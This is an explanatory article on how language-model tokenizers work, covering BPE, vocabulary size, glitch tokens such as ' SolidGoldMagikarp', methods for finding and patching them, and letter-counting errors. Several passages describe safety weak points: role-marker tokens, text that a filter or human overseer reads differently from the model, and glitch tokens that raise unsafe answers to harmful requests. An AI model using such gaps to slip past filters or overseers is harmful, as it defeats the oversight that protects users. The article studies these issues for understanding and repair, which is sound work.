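# Tokenization and the Perceptual Blind Spots of Language Models

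## How a language model receives text

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The model can process only numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the incoming text into pieces and replaces each piece with a number. Each piece, called a token, can be a word, part of a word, a single character, or some of the bytes in which a computer stores a character. Every token comes from a fixed list called the vocabulary, and its number, the token ID, is its position in that list. The model also outputs token IDs, which the tokenizer turns back into text.

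Most users never notice tokenization. Developers see it mainly on their bills, because companies charge by the token. OpenAI still counts input to its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra this way. Tokenization also determines which differences between two texts reach the model directly and which it can only pick up indirectly. Researchers have linked it to models that miscount the letters of a common word, models that cannot repeat certain strings, and filters that let harmful text through, though how much the tokenizer contributes varies from case to case. In *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) criticize developers for treating tokenization as an afterthought and often reusing an old tokenizer without checking that it suits the new job.

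### From the keyboard to a list of numbers

The sentence "tiktoken is great!", an example from *How to count tokens with tiktoken* (Sanders, 2022), illustrates the steps. Tiktoken is OpenAI's tokenizer software. Typing the sentence produces 18 characters, including the two spaces. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, including invisible ones, assigns 116 to t, 105 to i, 32 to the space and 33 to the exclamation mark.

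The computer then stores those numbers as bytes, each of which can only hold a value from 0 to 255. The usual scheme, UTF-8, uses one byte for each unaccented English letter, digit or common punctuation mark, and two, three or four bytes for other characters. For example, the Japanese character お has the Unicode number 12,362, which UTF-8 stores as the three bytes 227, 129 and 138.

With the vocabulary that OpenAI made for GPT-4, the tokenizer groups the 18 bytes into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Each space is part of the same token as the word after it. The model receives only the six token IDs, which are 83, 1609, 5963, 374, 2294 and 0. The sentence contains the letter t three times, but the ID for a lone "t", 83, appears only once. The other two are inside "token" and " great", and nothing in the IDs 5963 and 2294 indicates that those tokens contain a t.

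Tokenization is reversible, so no information has been lost at this point. The documentation for OpenAI's *tiktoken* includes an example that encodes "hello world" and decodes the result back to the same text. But decoding requires the tokenizer's vocabulary list, and the model has no copy of it.

Some tokenizers discard information before they split the text. Hugging Face's guide *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) describes a pipeline in which a "normalizer" can clean up the text first. If the normalizer converts the text to lowercase, "HELLO WORLD" and "hello world" become identical, and no amount of training will let the model tell them apart. The tokenizer for Meta's Llama models skips this stage.

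Tokens can be smaller than a character, though this is rare in English. Sanders also encodes お誕生日おめでとう ("happy birthday"), which is nine characters and 27 bytes long. It takes 14 tokens with GPT-3's vocabulary and nine with GPT-4's. Those nine tokens do not match the nine characters, because 誕 is split into two tokens, neither of which is a character on its own, and the last two characters share one token.

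### Building a vocabulary by merging pairs

The usual way to choose the pieces is byte-pair encoding, or BPE, which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to language because translation systems of the time had vocabularies of only 30,000 to 50,000 whole words. German speakers can build a new compound whenever they need one, so a list of whole words will always miss some. Splitting text into single letters would solve that problem but produce very long sequences. BPE is a compromise that keeps common words as single units and breaks rare ones into parts.

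The procedure starts with single characters and counts how often each adjacent pair occurs in a body of text. It merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, then counts again, repeating for as many rounds as the designer chose. The final vocabulary contains the original characters plus one entry for each merge.

Sennrich and colleagues illustrate this with four words: low, lowest, newer and wider. Without their end-of-word marker, four pairs (l+o, o+w, w+e and e+r) occur twice each at the start, and the tie goes to the pair that comes first in the text.

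| Merge | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|
| none yet | l·o·w, l·o·w·e·s·t, n·e·w·e·r, w·i·d·e·r |
| l + o | lo·w, lo·w·e·s·t, n·e·w·e·r, w·i·d·e·r |
| lo + w | low, low·e·s·t, n·e·w·e·r, w·i·d·e·r |
| e + r | low, low·e·s·t, n·e·w·er, w·i·d·er |

After the third merge no pair occurs more than once, so this is a sensible place to stop. The vocabulary has 13 entries: ten letters, then "lo", "low" and "er".

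To tokenize "lower", a word that was not in the training text, the tokenizer splits it into l, o, w, e, r and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The first merge gives lo·w·e·r, the second gives low·e·r, and the third gives low·er, so the word becomes two tokens, low|er.

That split comes from counting, even though it looks like a stem and an ending. If the first tie had gone to w+e, the same four words would have produced the merges w+e and l+o, and "lower" would have been split into lo|we|r. The splits in real tokenizers also need not match word structure. OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-3 splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into ant|idis|establishment|arian|ism. The one for GPT-4 separates "establish" from "ment", and neither tokenizer makes "anti" or "dis" a separate token in that word.

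Suppose the 13 entries are numbered 0 to 12 in order of appearance, so that l is 0, o is 1, w is 2, "low" is 11 and "er" is 12. The word "lower" then becomes the list 11, 12, and "low" becomes 11. The word "owl" has the same three letters as "low", but no merge applies to it, so it becomes 1, 2, 0. The spelling shows that "low" and "owl" are anagrams, but their lists share no numbers.

The toy vocabulary could also spell "lower" in other ways, such as lo|w|er or l|o|w|e|r. In total, six token sequences decode to the word. BPE is deterministic, so the tokenizer always outputs low|er. This is the canonical tokenization, the one sequence that a tokenizer produces for a given text. A model can process any of the six, since all are valid lists of IDs, but its training data normally contains only the canonical one.

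Tokenizers for current models apply the same idea to far more text, and most start from the 256 possible byte values instead of letters. Starting from bytes lets them encode any text, including emoji and scripts the designers never considered, though in the worst case each byte becomes its own token.

### Why the list is so long

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) compares the vocabularies of several well-known models with that of Llama 2, an earlier Meta model.

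| Model | Vocabulary size | Entries shared with Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Mistral | 32,768 | 24,184 |
| OLMo | 100,278 | 9,580 |
| Llama 3 | 128,256 | 9,651 |
| GPT-4o | 200,019 | 13,324 |

A larger vocabulary makes token sequences shorter. Meta roughly quadrupled the vocabulary between Llama 2 and Llama 3, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the average token in a sample of English grew from 3.17 to 3.94 characters. A passage of 1,000 characters therefore takes about 254 tokens instead of 315. Computation can fall by a larger proportion. In the basic transformer, the design behind most language models, the calculation for each token draws on every token before it, so the number of token pairs grows with the square of the sequence length. A fifth fewer tokens means about a third fewer pairs. More text also fits within the model's length limit,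 and customers who pay by the token pay less.

A larger vocabulary makes the model bigger, because each entry needs its own set of learned numbers. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the two gpt-oss models share a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and store 2,880 numbers for each, which comes to about 579 million. A second table of the same size turns the model's results back into scores for the next token. Together the tables hold 1.16 billion numbers, which is between 5 and 6 percent of the smaller model and 1 percent of the larger one. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) write in *Solar Open Technical Report* that above 100 billion parameters the table's overhead becomes negligible and a large vocabulary is attractive.

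A less visible drawback of a larger vocabulary is that entries added from further down the frequency list are rarer, so the model is trained on fewer examples of each.

### What the model is given and what it has to learn

The model first looks up each token ID in a table. Each row of the table is an embedding, a list of numbers, learned in training, that represents one token. If the vocabulary has V tokens and each embedding has d numbers, the table is a matrix E with V rows and d columns. A text with the IDs t₁, t₂, …, tₙ enters the model as the rows E[t₁], E[t₂], …, E[tₙ]. The table in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 50,257 rows.

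The ID is only a row number. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) shows that GPT-2 encodes "Hello world" as 15496, 995. SmolLM3, a small open model, encodes it as 9906, 1917. If someone shuffled all the IDs before training and used the new numbering throughout, the model would learn just as well.

The rows usually start as random numbers. Training adjusts them until they help with prediction, and tokens that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar rows. This captures meaning well. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* points out that " red", " Red" and "Red" are three different tokens, though a person sees one word with or without a capital. Their rows start out unrelated, but the training text provides plenty of evidence that they belong together, because people use all three to write about the same things.

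Spelling is harder to learn because so little of the evidence is about letters. Row 11 of the toy table stands for "low", but the number 11 doesn't indicate that the word begins with an l. The model has to learn this from other evidence, such as typos. When someone mistypes "low" as "lwo", the toy tokenizer outputs l|w|o, so three single letters appear where token 11 would normally be. Spelling lists and dictionaries also help. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Kaushal and Mahowald, which holds that tokens acquire information about their characters partly because the tokenizer splits related strings in different ways and partly because certain letters go with certain parts of speech.

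So the model does not receive letters as input, but it may still have learned about them. The shape of a letter is even less accessible. Zimmerman and colleagues give the example of c, whose shape a text-only model can know only from a description, such as "a circle with a piece missing on the right."

### Markers for who is speaking

A chat window shows separate messages with a name or colour for each speaker, but the model receives the whole conversation as one list of IDs. To keep the parts distinct, developers reserve some vocabulary entries as special tokens. These mark where each message starts, who wrote it and where it ends, and do not represent ordinary text.

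In OpenAI's published format for its gpt-oss models, each message opens with a start marker and the name of a role, such as "system", "developer" or "user". Another marker introduces the text, and an end marker closes it. After the user's question, the software adds one more start marker and the word "assistant", and the model replies by continuing from there. Other developers give each role its own marker. In a Microsoft vocabulary file on Hugging Face, the ID of the marker that opens the user's turn is 200021, and the assistant's is 200019.

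OpenAI trained gpt-oss to resolve conflicting instructions by role, giving priority to the system message, then the developer, the user, the assistant and finally tool output. The model's main evidence of who is speaking is the special tokens that mark each message and the role names that accompany them. Software that prepares a conversation must therefore prevent users from producing a marker's ID by typing its characters. Alqahtani and colleagues include the handling of special tokens among the security questions that tokenizer design raises.

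### A vocabulary older than the model

Developers usually finish the tokenizer before they start to train the model. *Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation* (2025) explains that the tokenizer is trained separately and with a different goal, to compress its own training text as tightly as possible, and that text unlike that sample, such as code in a company's private programming language, compresses badly.

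The sample used to build the vocabulary can differ from the text that the model later learns from. Meta took 100,000 of Llama 3's tokens from OpenAI's tiktoken and added 28,000 for languages other than English, so most of that vocabulary reflects choices another company made for its own models. OpenAI built the gpt-oss vocabulary by extending the one it already used for GPT-4o. Alqahtani and colleagues concede that such reuse is common and often reasonable, because it saves work and keeps models compatible. Zimmerman and colleagues note, however, that developers often use the same text for both the vocabulary and the first embeddings. When the two texts differ, the vocabulary can contain a token that hardly ever appears in training. That token's row in the embedding table then stays close to the random numbers it started with.

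### Three readers of one text

When a company runs a chatbot, the model is rarely the only reader of the text. Many companies add a safety filter, a separate classifier that flags or blocks harmful content in the model's input or output. In its gpt-oss model card, OpenAI warns developers who run the models themselves that they may need to add safeguards to match the protections it builds into the systems around its hosted models. Another reader is the human overseer, who might be a reviewer going through logs, a developer testing the product or an employee approving what an automated assistant is about to do.

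A language model, its filter and its human overseer receive the same text in different forms. The model receives token IDs from its own tokenizer. A filter that is itself a language model also receives token IDs, but its tokenizer may use a different vocabulary and split the text differently. For example, fewer than a third of Llama 2's tokens are in Llama 3's vocabulary, though Meta made both models. The overseer sees shapes on a screen, which depend on the font and omit any character that has no visible shape. A text that seems harmless in one of these forms can therefore have a quite different meaning in another.

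A tokenizer resembles a sense organ because it processes outside input before anything else does, passing on some differences explicitly while leaving others to be inferred or dropping them. Sensory ecology studies what information organisms take from their surroundings. We can use the standards it applies to animals to test, case by case, whether the resemblance is more than a figure of speech.

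## SolidGoldMagikarp and other tokens that models barely learned

Entry 43453 in GPT-2's vocabulary is the string " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space in front. When users asked ChatGPT to repeat it in early 2023, the model answered "distribute" instead. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, reported this entry and more than a hundred others that caused abnormal output, and people soon called them glitch tokens.

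Rumbelow and Watkins found these tokens by accident. They were sorting the rows of the embedding table into clusters of similar meaning, and for each cluster they looked up the token nearest its centre, expecting a typical member. Instead, the same few strings kept turning up whatever the cluster was about. Some were control characters, and others were long run-together names such as " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of their rows lay closest to the average of all 50,257 rows, as if the tokens had no particular meaning. The researchers had first guessed, wrongly, that these rows lay closest to zero.

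### Asking for the string back

Web searches turned up little about the names, so Rumbelow and Watkins prompted the models about them. They wrote twelve versions of a request to repeat a string and gave them to a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Repetition is one of the easiest tasks for such a model, but it failed in many ways. Asked to repeat "StreamerBot", it answered "You're a jerk." Other times it said it couldn't hear, gave a different word, such as "idiosyncrasy" for " guiIcon", or spelled out a string unrelated to the request.

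Some replies also changed between attempts, although the researchers had set the temperature to zero. At that setting, a model should always pick its most probable next token and so give the same reply every time. The researchers guessed that several continuations were almost equally probable, so tiny rounding errors changed which one ranked highest.

Rumbelow and Watkins then tested all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, and the GPT-3 model repeated all but a few thousand. They gave the rest to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374 that neither model handled properly. They judged about 133 of these "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The second group was mostly word endings that rarely stand alone. For example, ChatGPT returned "ysics" as "physics" and "ignty" as "sovereignty". That looks more like autocorrection than a failure to recognise the token, and later counts of glitch tokens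 depend heavily on whether they include such cases.

By 14 February 2023 ChatGPT had stopped misbehaving on these strings, apparently because OpenAI had patched it. GPT-3 still did.

### Usernames, shop pages and game logs

SolidGoldMagikarp is the username of a Reddit account. Readers commenting on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced the name to r/counting, a forum whose members count towards infinity, one number per comment. A leaderboard of the most active members, who had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times, listed SolidGoldMagikarp along with TheNitromeFan, Smartstocks, Adinida and RandomRedditorWithNo. A name attached to that many comments appears often enough for byte-pair encoding (BPE) to make it a token.

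*SolidGoldMagikarp III* (Watkins and Rumbelow, 2023) traces most of the others to their sources. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" came from the code behind an online shop's product pages. "ForgeModLoader" came from log files of the game Minecraft, and ten more tokens came from a single game about building rockets. Three Japanese tokens seem to be in the vocabulary because of a promotion in which an ice-cream chain sponsored a dungeon in the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons.

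All this text is repetitive, and much of it was written by machines, so a developer choosing training text would have good reason to leave it out. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that OpenAI built the vocabulary from a rough scrape of the web but trained the models on a cleaner selection, leaving some entries with almost no examples.

When asked to repeat " TheNitromeFan", ChatGPT answered "182". One commenter noticed that the models treated several of the usernames as numbers, and suggested that the names had appeared in the training data only among the numbers of r/counting. If so, the model had learned something about the token, but only from a misleading context.

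### How an entry can go unlearned

BPE also produces such tokens without any filtering, because it keeps every intermediate piece it builds on the way to a longer one. In the toy vocabulary from the previous section, l, o, r and "lo" never occur on their own in the four tokenized training words, because BPE merges them all into "low" and "er". So if a model were trained on those words, four of its 13 tokens would never appear in the data.

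Lao Mein (2024), in *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, found the same thing in GPT-2's vocabulary. Watkins and Rumbelow could not find the source of the token " practition", which is not a word. It is left over from " practitioner" and " practitioners", which have their own tokens. In an open recreation of GPT-2's training data, Lao Mein found " practition" in only 13 places, mostly in misspellings and words broken across lines. Token IDs reveal such leftovers because BPE numbers its merges in order. " TheNitrome" is 42089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42090, so the shorter piece rarely appeared outside the longer one.

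Lao Mein doubts that developers filtered most glitch tokens out of the training data. That seems right for fragments, which are rare even without filtering because the tokenizer uses larger tokens that contain them. But this cannot fully explain " SolidGoldMagikarp", which is the longest entry in its family and so has no larger token to replace it.

Either way, the embedding table is where the damage occurs. Training adjusts a token's input row only when the token appears in the text. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step to keep them from growing too large. In a simple version, with learning rate η and decay λ, each step changes the row for token t like this:

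E[t] ← (1 − ηλ) · E[t] − η · g

Here g is the correction that comes from the text, and it is zero whenever t is absent. A token that is absent for k steps therefore keeps only (1 − ηλ)ᵏ of its random starting row, which fades towards zero over a long training run. Without weight decay, the row does not change. In both cases, the rest of the network receives numbers that carry no information about the string.

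Besides being unable to read a token that never appeared in its training text, a model has trouble writing it. At every position in the text, the model assigns a score to each token in the vocabulary, and training lowers the scores of the wrong ones. A token that never appears is always wrong, so its score ends up very low everywhere, even in the rare case where a user asks for that token.

This second process pushes all the unused tokens in much the same direction. GPT-2 uses the same table for input and output, and a commenter on the original post argued that this is why its strange tokens sat so close together.

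### Searching a vocabulary systematically

Rumbelow and Watkins needed two models and a good deal of judgement to compile their list. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned the search into a procedure that works on any model with public weights. They call the tokens "under-trained", a term that describes the cause rather than any particular symptom.

Their procedure first uses only the tokenizer, decoding each token into text and encoding that text again. If this returns a different ID, the original token is unreachable, meaning that no typed text can produce it. Cohere's Command R model had over 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens. The procedure sets aside unreachable tokens and tokens that hold only part of a character's bytes, because neither kind can go into an ordinary test prompt.

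Next it ranks the remaining tokens by how untrained their rows look. Where a model has separate input and output tables, the measure is the norm of the input row, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A norm near zero suggests a row that weight decay has worn away. Where one table does both jobs, the norm is less useful, and Land and Bartolo compare directions instead. They average the output rows of tokens that are certain to be unused, such as placeholders and byte values that never occur in UTF-8, to get a reference row u. The score for token t is the cosine distance

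1 − (E[t] · u) / (‖E[t]‖ ‖u‖)

which is zero when the row points exactly the same way as the unused ones.

In the last step, Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2 percent of tokens by prompting the model. They place each token in three very repetitive texts, where any normal token would be the obvious continuation. They count a token as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1 percent in all three.

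Land and Bartolo checked their method on OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its training data. Their scores closely matched how often each token had occurred in training, from absent tokens to the most common. They also ran the prompting test on all 49,575 eligible tokens. It confirmed 191, of which 175 were in the most suspicious 2 percent, so testing only that 2 percent would have missed about one in twelve.

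| Model | Source of vocabulary | Vocabulary size | Confirmed tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | its own | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | its own training text | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 50,280 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenAI's, extended | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | OpenAI's, extended | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.62% |
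| Gemma 2B | its own | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Gemma 7B | same as Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.31% |

The first four rows are good evidence that borrowing a vocabulary creates under-trained tokens, although the models also differ in other ways. GPT-NeoX's developers built its vocabulary from the model's own training text, and it has ten confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo uses nearly the same vocabulary with different training text and has 178. GPT-J likewise borrowed GPT-2's vocabulary and has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is among those confirmed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

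The two Gemma models share a vocabulary, yet the smaller one has four times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. The fit between vocabulary and training text therefore can't be the only influence on the count.

A single document can be enough to create a bad token. In the published tokenizer data for StarCoder2, a model for writing code, Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens to one document demonstrating how long a Java variable name can be. Another file, a list of solutions to a word game sorted by dialect, added Swiss German words to the vocabulary. This can happen because BPE counts occurrences regardless of whether they come from a thousand documents or one. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much a single document can contribute. They also advise developers to build the vocabulary from text that resembles the training data, and to check for under-trained tokens after a small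 trial run, while the vocabulary is still easy to change.

For models with secret weights, they could only guess at likely tokens and ask the model to copy them. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many of the tokens they tried. Some of their candidates for Anthropic's Claude 2.1 also caused trouble, but none did in Claude 3. The same test still turns up oddities in newer models. Willison (2025) drew attention to an exploration of two DeepSeek models, which variously took the token " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression.

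### Lottery spam in GPT-5's vocabulary

Land and Bartolo noticed that some tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary seemed to come from Chinese advertisements. OpenAI kept this vocabulary for GPT-5. In 2025, it released the weights of the two gpt-oss models, which use an extended version of the same vocabulary. This let outsiders inspect the trained embeddings of these tokens for the first time.

About 936 rows in that table have very low norms, as one would expect of tokens that training never touched. The English tokens with the highest norms, around 245, are words such as " accordingly" and " code". Among tokens outside the basic English character set, many of those with the highest norms, around 200, come from Chinese lottery, gambling and pornography sites, and others are fragments of Abkhaz and Armenian. If weight decay shrinks the rows of unused tokens, these non-English tokens should have small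 norms, and nobody has given a good explanation of why they don't.

A token's row can have a high norm even when the model hasn't learned the token. The row for one lottery phrase has a norm of 207.7, but neither gpt-oss model nor any of three versions of GPT-5 translated the phrase correctly in four attempts each. A search limited to rows with small norms, like the one Land and Bartolo use for most models, would miss it.

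GPT-5 translated 18 of 49 high-norm Chinese tokens correctly on all four attempts and failed on 19 every time. Anthropic's Claude 4, used as a comparison, always answered correctly, so the phrases are not inherently hard to translate. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 produced a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". It had learned roughly what the token means but not which string it stands for.

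These results are evidence about what is in OpenAI's training data, which the company keeps secret. A model cannot work out the meaning of a single-token phrase from its characters, so if it translates the phrase correctly, the token almost certainly appeared in its training data. By this reasoning, GPT-5's training data included phrases from adult websites. OpenAI may not have collected the websites themselves, because the code-sharing site GitHub hosts spam and lists of banned phrases for content moderation. The models did better on phrases that get more hits on GitHub (a rank correlation of 0.448), though those phrases may simply be more common everywhere.

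Failure to translate is weaker evidence. The model may have met a token a few times and learned too little to use it.

### Replacing the token and keeping the text

A developer who finds glitch tokens in a finished model can't easily remove them, since the vocabulary is built into the embedding table. Until recently, most repairs changed the model itself. GlitchProber adjusts the model's internal activations as it runs. GlitchCleaner adds a small set of extra weights that switch on for the affected tokens. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced GlitchEdit, which rewrites a bad token's embedding row by blending in the rows of normal neighbours.

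*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, leaves the model and tokenizer unchanged and edits only the list of token IDs that passes between them. Its software replaces any glitch token in the list with other tokens that spell exactly the same text. In one example, the model received "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, as a single glitch token and described a fort-building game. After GlitchPatch replaced the token, the model gave a relevant answer.

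This depends on models handling token sequences that their tokenizers would not normally produce, which they often can. The simplest version would be to delete the merge that creates the bad token. Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B. It repaired 36.82 percent of the glitch tokens but broke 9.73 percent of the normal ones, and the total number of glitch tokens rose. This is again because BPE builds long tokens out of shorter ones. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8, for instance, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer needs it to build "Infrastructure", which works well.

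GlitchPatch therefore makes a separate decision for each bad token. It considers the ways of spelling the string with normal tokens, uses a quick estimate to pick up to eight promising ones, and tests those on the model. Each candidate must first pass three basic checks. Twelve further test questions then give it a score:

U = N_fix / 12 − 2 · N_reg / m₊ − 0.02 · Δ / 8

N_fix is the number of questions that the model got wrong before the replacement and gets right after it, and N_reg is the number for which the reverse is true. m₊ is the number it originally got right, and Δ is the number of tokens added. Suppose the model originally answered four of the twelve questions correctly, and a two-token replacement fixes six more. The score is 0.5 − 0.0025, or about 0.50. If the same replacement also breaks one of the original four, the penalty of 2 × 1/4 cancels the gain. GlitchPatch adopts the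 best candidate only if it scores above 0.05 and then passes four new questions.

Tang and colleagues tested ten open models, including Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8, with vocabularies from 32,000 to 262,144 entries. GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85.10 percent of glitch tokens, compared with 70.73 percent for GlitchCleaner, 58.39 percent for GlitchEdit and 24.63 percent for GlitchProber. The average share of glitch tokens in a vocabulary fell from 14.88 to 2.27 percent. No normal token got worse, because text without a listed glitch token reaches the model unchanged. Building the list took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight data-centre chips, and the developer has to rebuild it whenever the model changes.

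This is the most direct evidence available about the cause. The characters and the model stay the same and only the IDs differ, so when the failure disappears, the original token was responsible. But the choice of replacement matters a great deal. Splitting every glitch token into single characters or bytes fixed only about half of them in the three models where Tang and colleagues tried it. About 5 percent of Qwen3.8's glitch tokens have no alternative spelling that GlitchPatch could use.

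Most users will rarely notice the difference, because few ordinary questions contain a glitch token. On four standard benchmarks, only 1.9 percent did. GlitchPatch altered 489 questions across the ten models and changed the outcome of seven, five of them for the better. It helped more on tasks that depend on the token itself. Five of the models had to answer questions about a named thing, copy a sentence or complete code, with a glitch token as the name or part of the text, and GlitchPatch raised their average accuracy from 45.2 to 67.8 percent. That improvement would matter to a company whose product name is a glitch token.

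Glitch tokens can also affect safety. On harmful requests that contained one, three of the models gave unsafe answers 23.4 percent of the time, and GlitchPatch reduced this to 6.1 percent. The wording was identical before and after, so the tokens must account for most of the drop. But there is no control without glitch tokens to show whether 6.1 percent is simply the models' normal rate. In the earlier GlitchEdit paper, Tang and colleagues reported a much larger drop, from 96.36 to 2.87 percent, and notified nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The starting rates of 96 and 23 percent differ so much that the rate clearly depends on the models and the test, so neither figure is a general estimate of the danger.

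### How many glitch tokens are there?

Tang and colleagues classify 15 percent of a model's vocabulary as glitch tokens, far more than Land and Bartolo found. Much of the gap comes from the definition. Tang and colleagues call a token a glitch if the model fails any one of three tasks: repeating it exactly, spelling it out letter by letter, and counting its characters. But models also have trouble spelling and counting letters in ordinary words, for reasons the next section discusses, and a model can know a word well without being able to spell it.

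The GlitchPatch paper also gives the counts under narrower definitions. Both Llama models compared below have vocabularies of the same size.

| Test | Model | Tokens that fail | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo's prompts | Llama 3 8B | 556 | 0.43% |
| Repetition | Llama 3.1 8B | 11,733 | 9.15% |
| Repetition or spelling | Llama 3.1 8B | 16,579 | 12.93% |
| Repetition, spelling or length | Llama 3.1 8B | 22,026 | 17.17% |

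Across all ten models, 265,098 tokens fail at least one test, but only 146,079 fail repetition. The model can repeat the other 45 percent but fails to spell them or give their length. Tang and colleagues defend the length test by arguing that models pass it for at least 80 percent of their tokens, so a failure reflects something about the particular token. That may be true, but the token could be long or oddly spelled rather than undertrained.

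Comparing large and small models suggests that the extra tests partly measure general ability. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has 6,148 more glitch tokens than the 70-billion-parameter version, though both use the same vocabulary. Tokens that the smaller model repeats correctly account for nearly three quarters of the difference. The smaller of the two Gemma 4 models fails 8 percent more tokens than the larger on repetition, but 34 percent more on the three tests together.

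Even on repetition alone, Tang and colleagues count 21 times as many failures as Land and Bartolo. The model versions differ slightly, and Land and Bartolo prompted only the most suspicious 2 percent of tokens, though in OLMo that shortcut missed few. The gap more likely comes from how strict each test is. Land and Bartolo repeat the token many times in the prompt and confirm it only if the model still gives it almost no probability. Tang and colleagues ask once and require an exact match, so a model that turns "ysics" into "physics" fails. Their figure is better for estimating how often a copying task might go wrong, while Land and Bartolo's is better for estimating how many tokens the model hardly learned. GlitchPatch fixes 82.24 percent of the tokens that fail repetition, almost the same as its headline rate.

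The term "glitch token" has also been applied to things that aren't tokens. The GlitchPatch paper cites *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a 2026 forum post about Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, as evidence that glitch tokens persist in the newest models. The post describes a short phrase of everyday words that often led the model to continue the user's message instead of answering it. Variations on the wording had the same effect. One commenter attributed this to the model losing track of who was speaking, which could happen without any faulty token in the vocabulary. Tang and colleagues' own tests are better evidence that glitch tokens persist. In those tests, Qwen3.8, a 2026 model, failed to repeat 16,884 of its 248,320 tokens.

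## Counting the letters in "strawberry"

From about 2024, people liked to test a new chatbot by asking how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". The answer is three, but even the largest models of the time often answered two. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4's tokenizer splits the word into three tokens, str|aw|berry.

To count the r's from those tokens, a model has to add up the number in each, which is 1, 0 and 2. A person can get the count by looking at the word, but the token IDs don't contain these numbers, so the model depends on whatever it learned in training about how "str", "aw" and "berry" are spelled.

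The way "strawberry" splits into tokens changes with capitals, spaces and punctuation. Rabe and colleagues list 16 ways of writing the word, such as in capitals or with a bracket in front, and these use 22 different tokens between them. The model has to learn how each of these tokens is spelled.

Tokenization explains why the letter count is missing from the input, and many people therefore blame it for the wrong answers. But a model can learn spelling from its training text, so it is less obvious why it still miscounts.

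### Long words and long tokens

If tokenization causes the errors, accuracy should depend on how the tokenizer splits the word. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model). In one task, the models had to give the total number of letters in a word. When they answered directly, their accuracy was 97.7 percent for English words that were a single token, but only 46.2 percent for words of six or more tokens. When they wrote out their reasoning first, accuracy fell from 100 to 75 percent between the same two groups of words.

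Word length may explain part of this apparently large effect of tokenization, because words with six tokens are also long, and the letters in long words are harder to count however the tokenizer splits them. Larni and colleagues did not match the groups for word length. The groups probably differ in familiarity too. The one-token group includes "getter" and "terminal", while the full word list contains entries like "osphresiology", the study of smell. The one-token group also has only 44 direct answers, one of them wrong.

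The direction of the effect is also odd. If hidden letters were the main problem, one-token words should be the hardest, because a single ID is the model's only clue to their letters.

Another comparison in the same study does control for length. Larni and colleagues matched each English word with a randomly generated string of the same number of letters. Random letters seldom form common sequences, so the tokenizers cut them into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 characters per token against 3.2 for English. Accuracy was usually higher on the random strings. After seeing four worked examples, the 9-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 gave the right length for 97 percent of random strings and 79 percent of English words. The 2-billion-parameter version did worse on random strings, at 64 percent, than on English words, at 75.5 percent.

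Across all their tasks and settings, Larni and colleagues found a statistically clear difference in 25 of 197 comparisons, and random strings were easier in 23 of those. Shorter tokens therefore seem to help when length is equal, though in most cases the effect was too small to detect. They also report that models did better on random strings than on English words with the same number of tokens. That comparison is unfair because, at the average number of letters per token, a six-token random string has about 11 letters and a six-token English word has about 19.

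Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CharBench*, asked the strawberry question itself on a much larger scale. They took 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from ordinary text, with each length equally common, and told seven models to reply with only a number. Some questions asked how often a letter occurred, and others asked for the position of its first or last occurrence. Uzan and Pinter then calculated how strongly correct answers correlated with features of the word. A correlation of zero means no linear relationship, and a negative one means that accuracy falls as the feature increases. GPT-4o, the best of the seven, had these results:

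| | Count a letter | Find its first position | Find its last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.45% | 64.65% | 63.14% |
| Correlation with word length | −0.099 | −0.136 | −0.180 |
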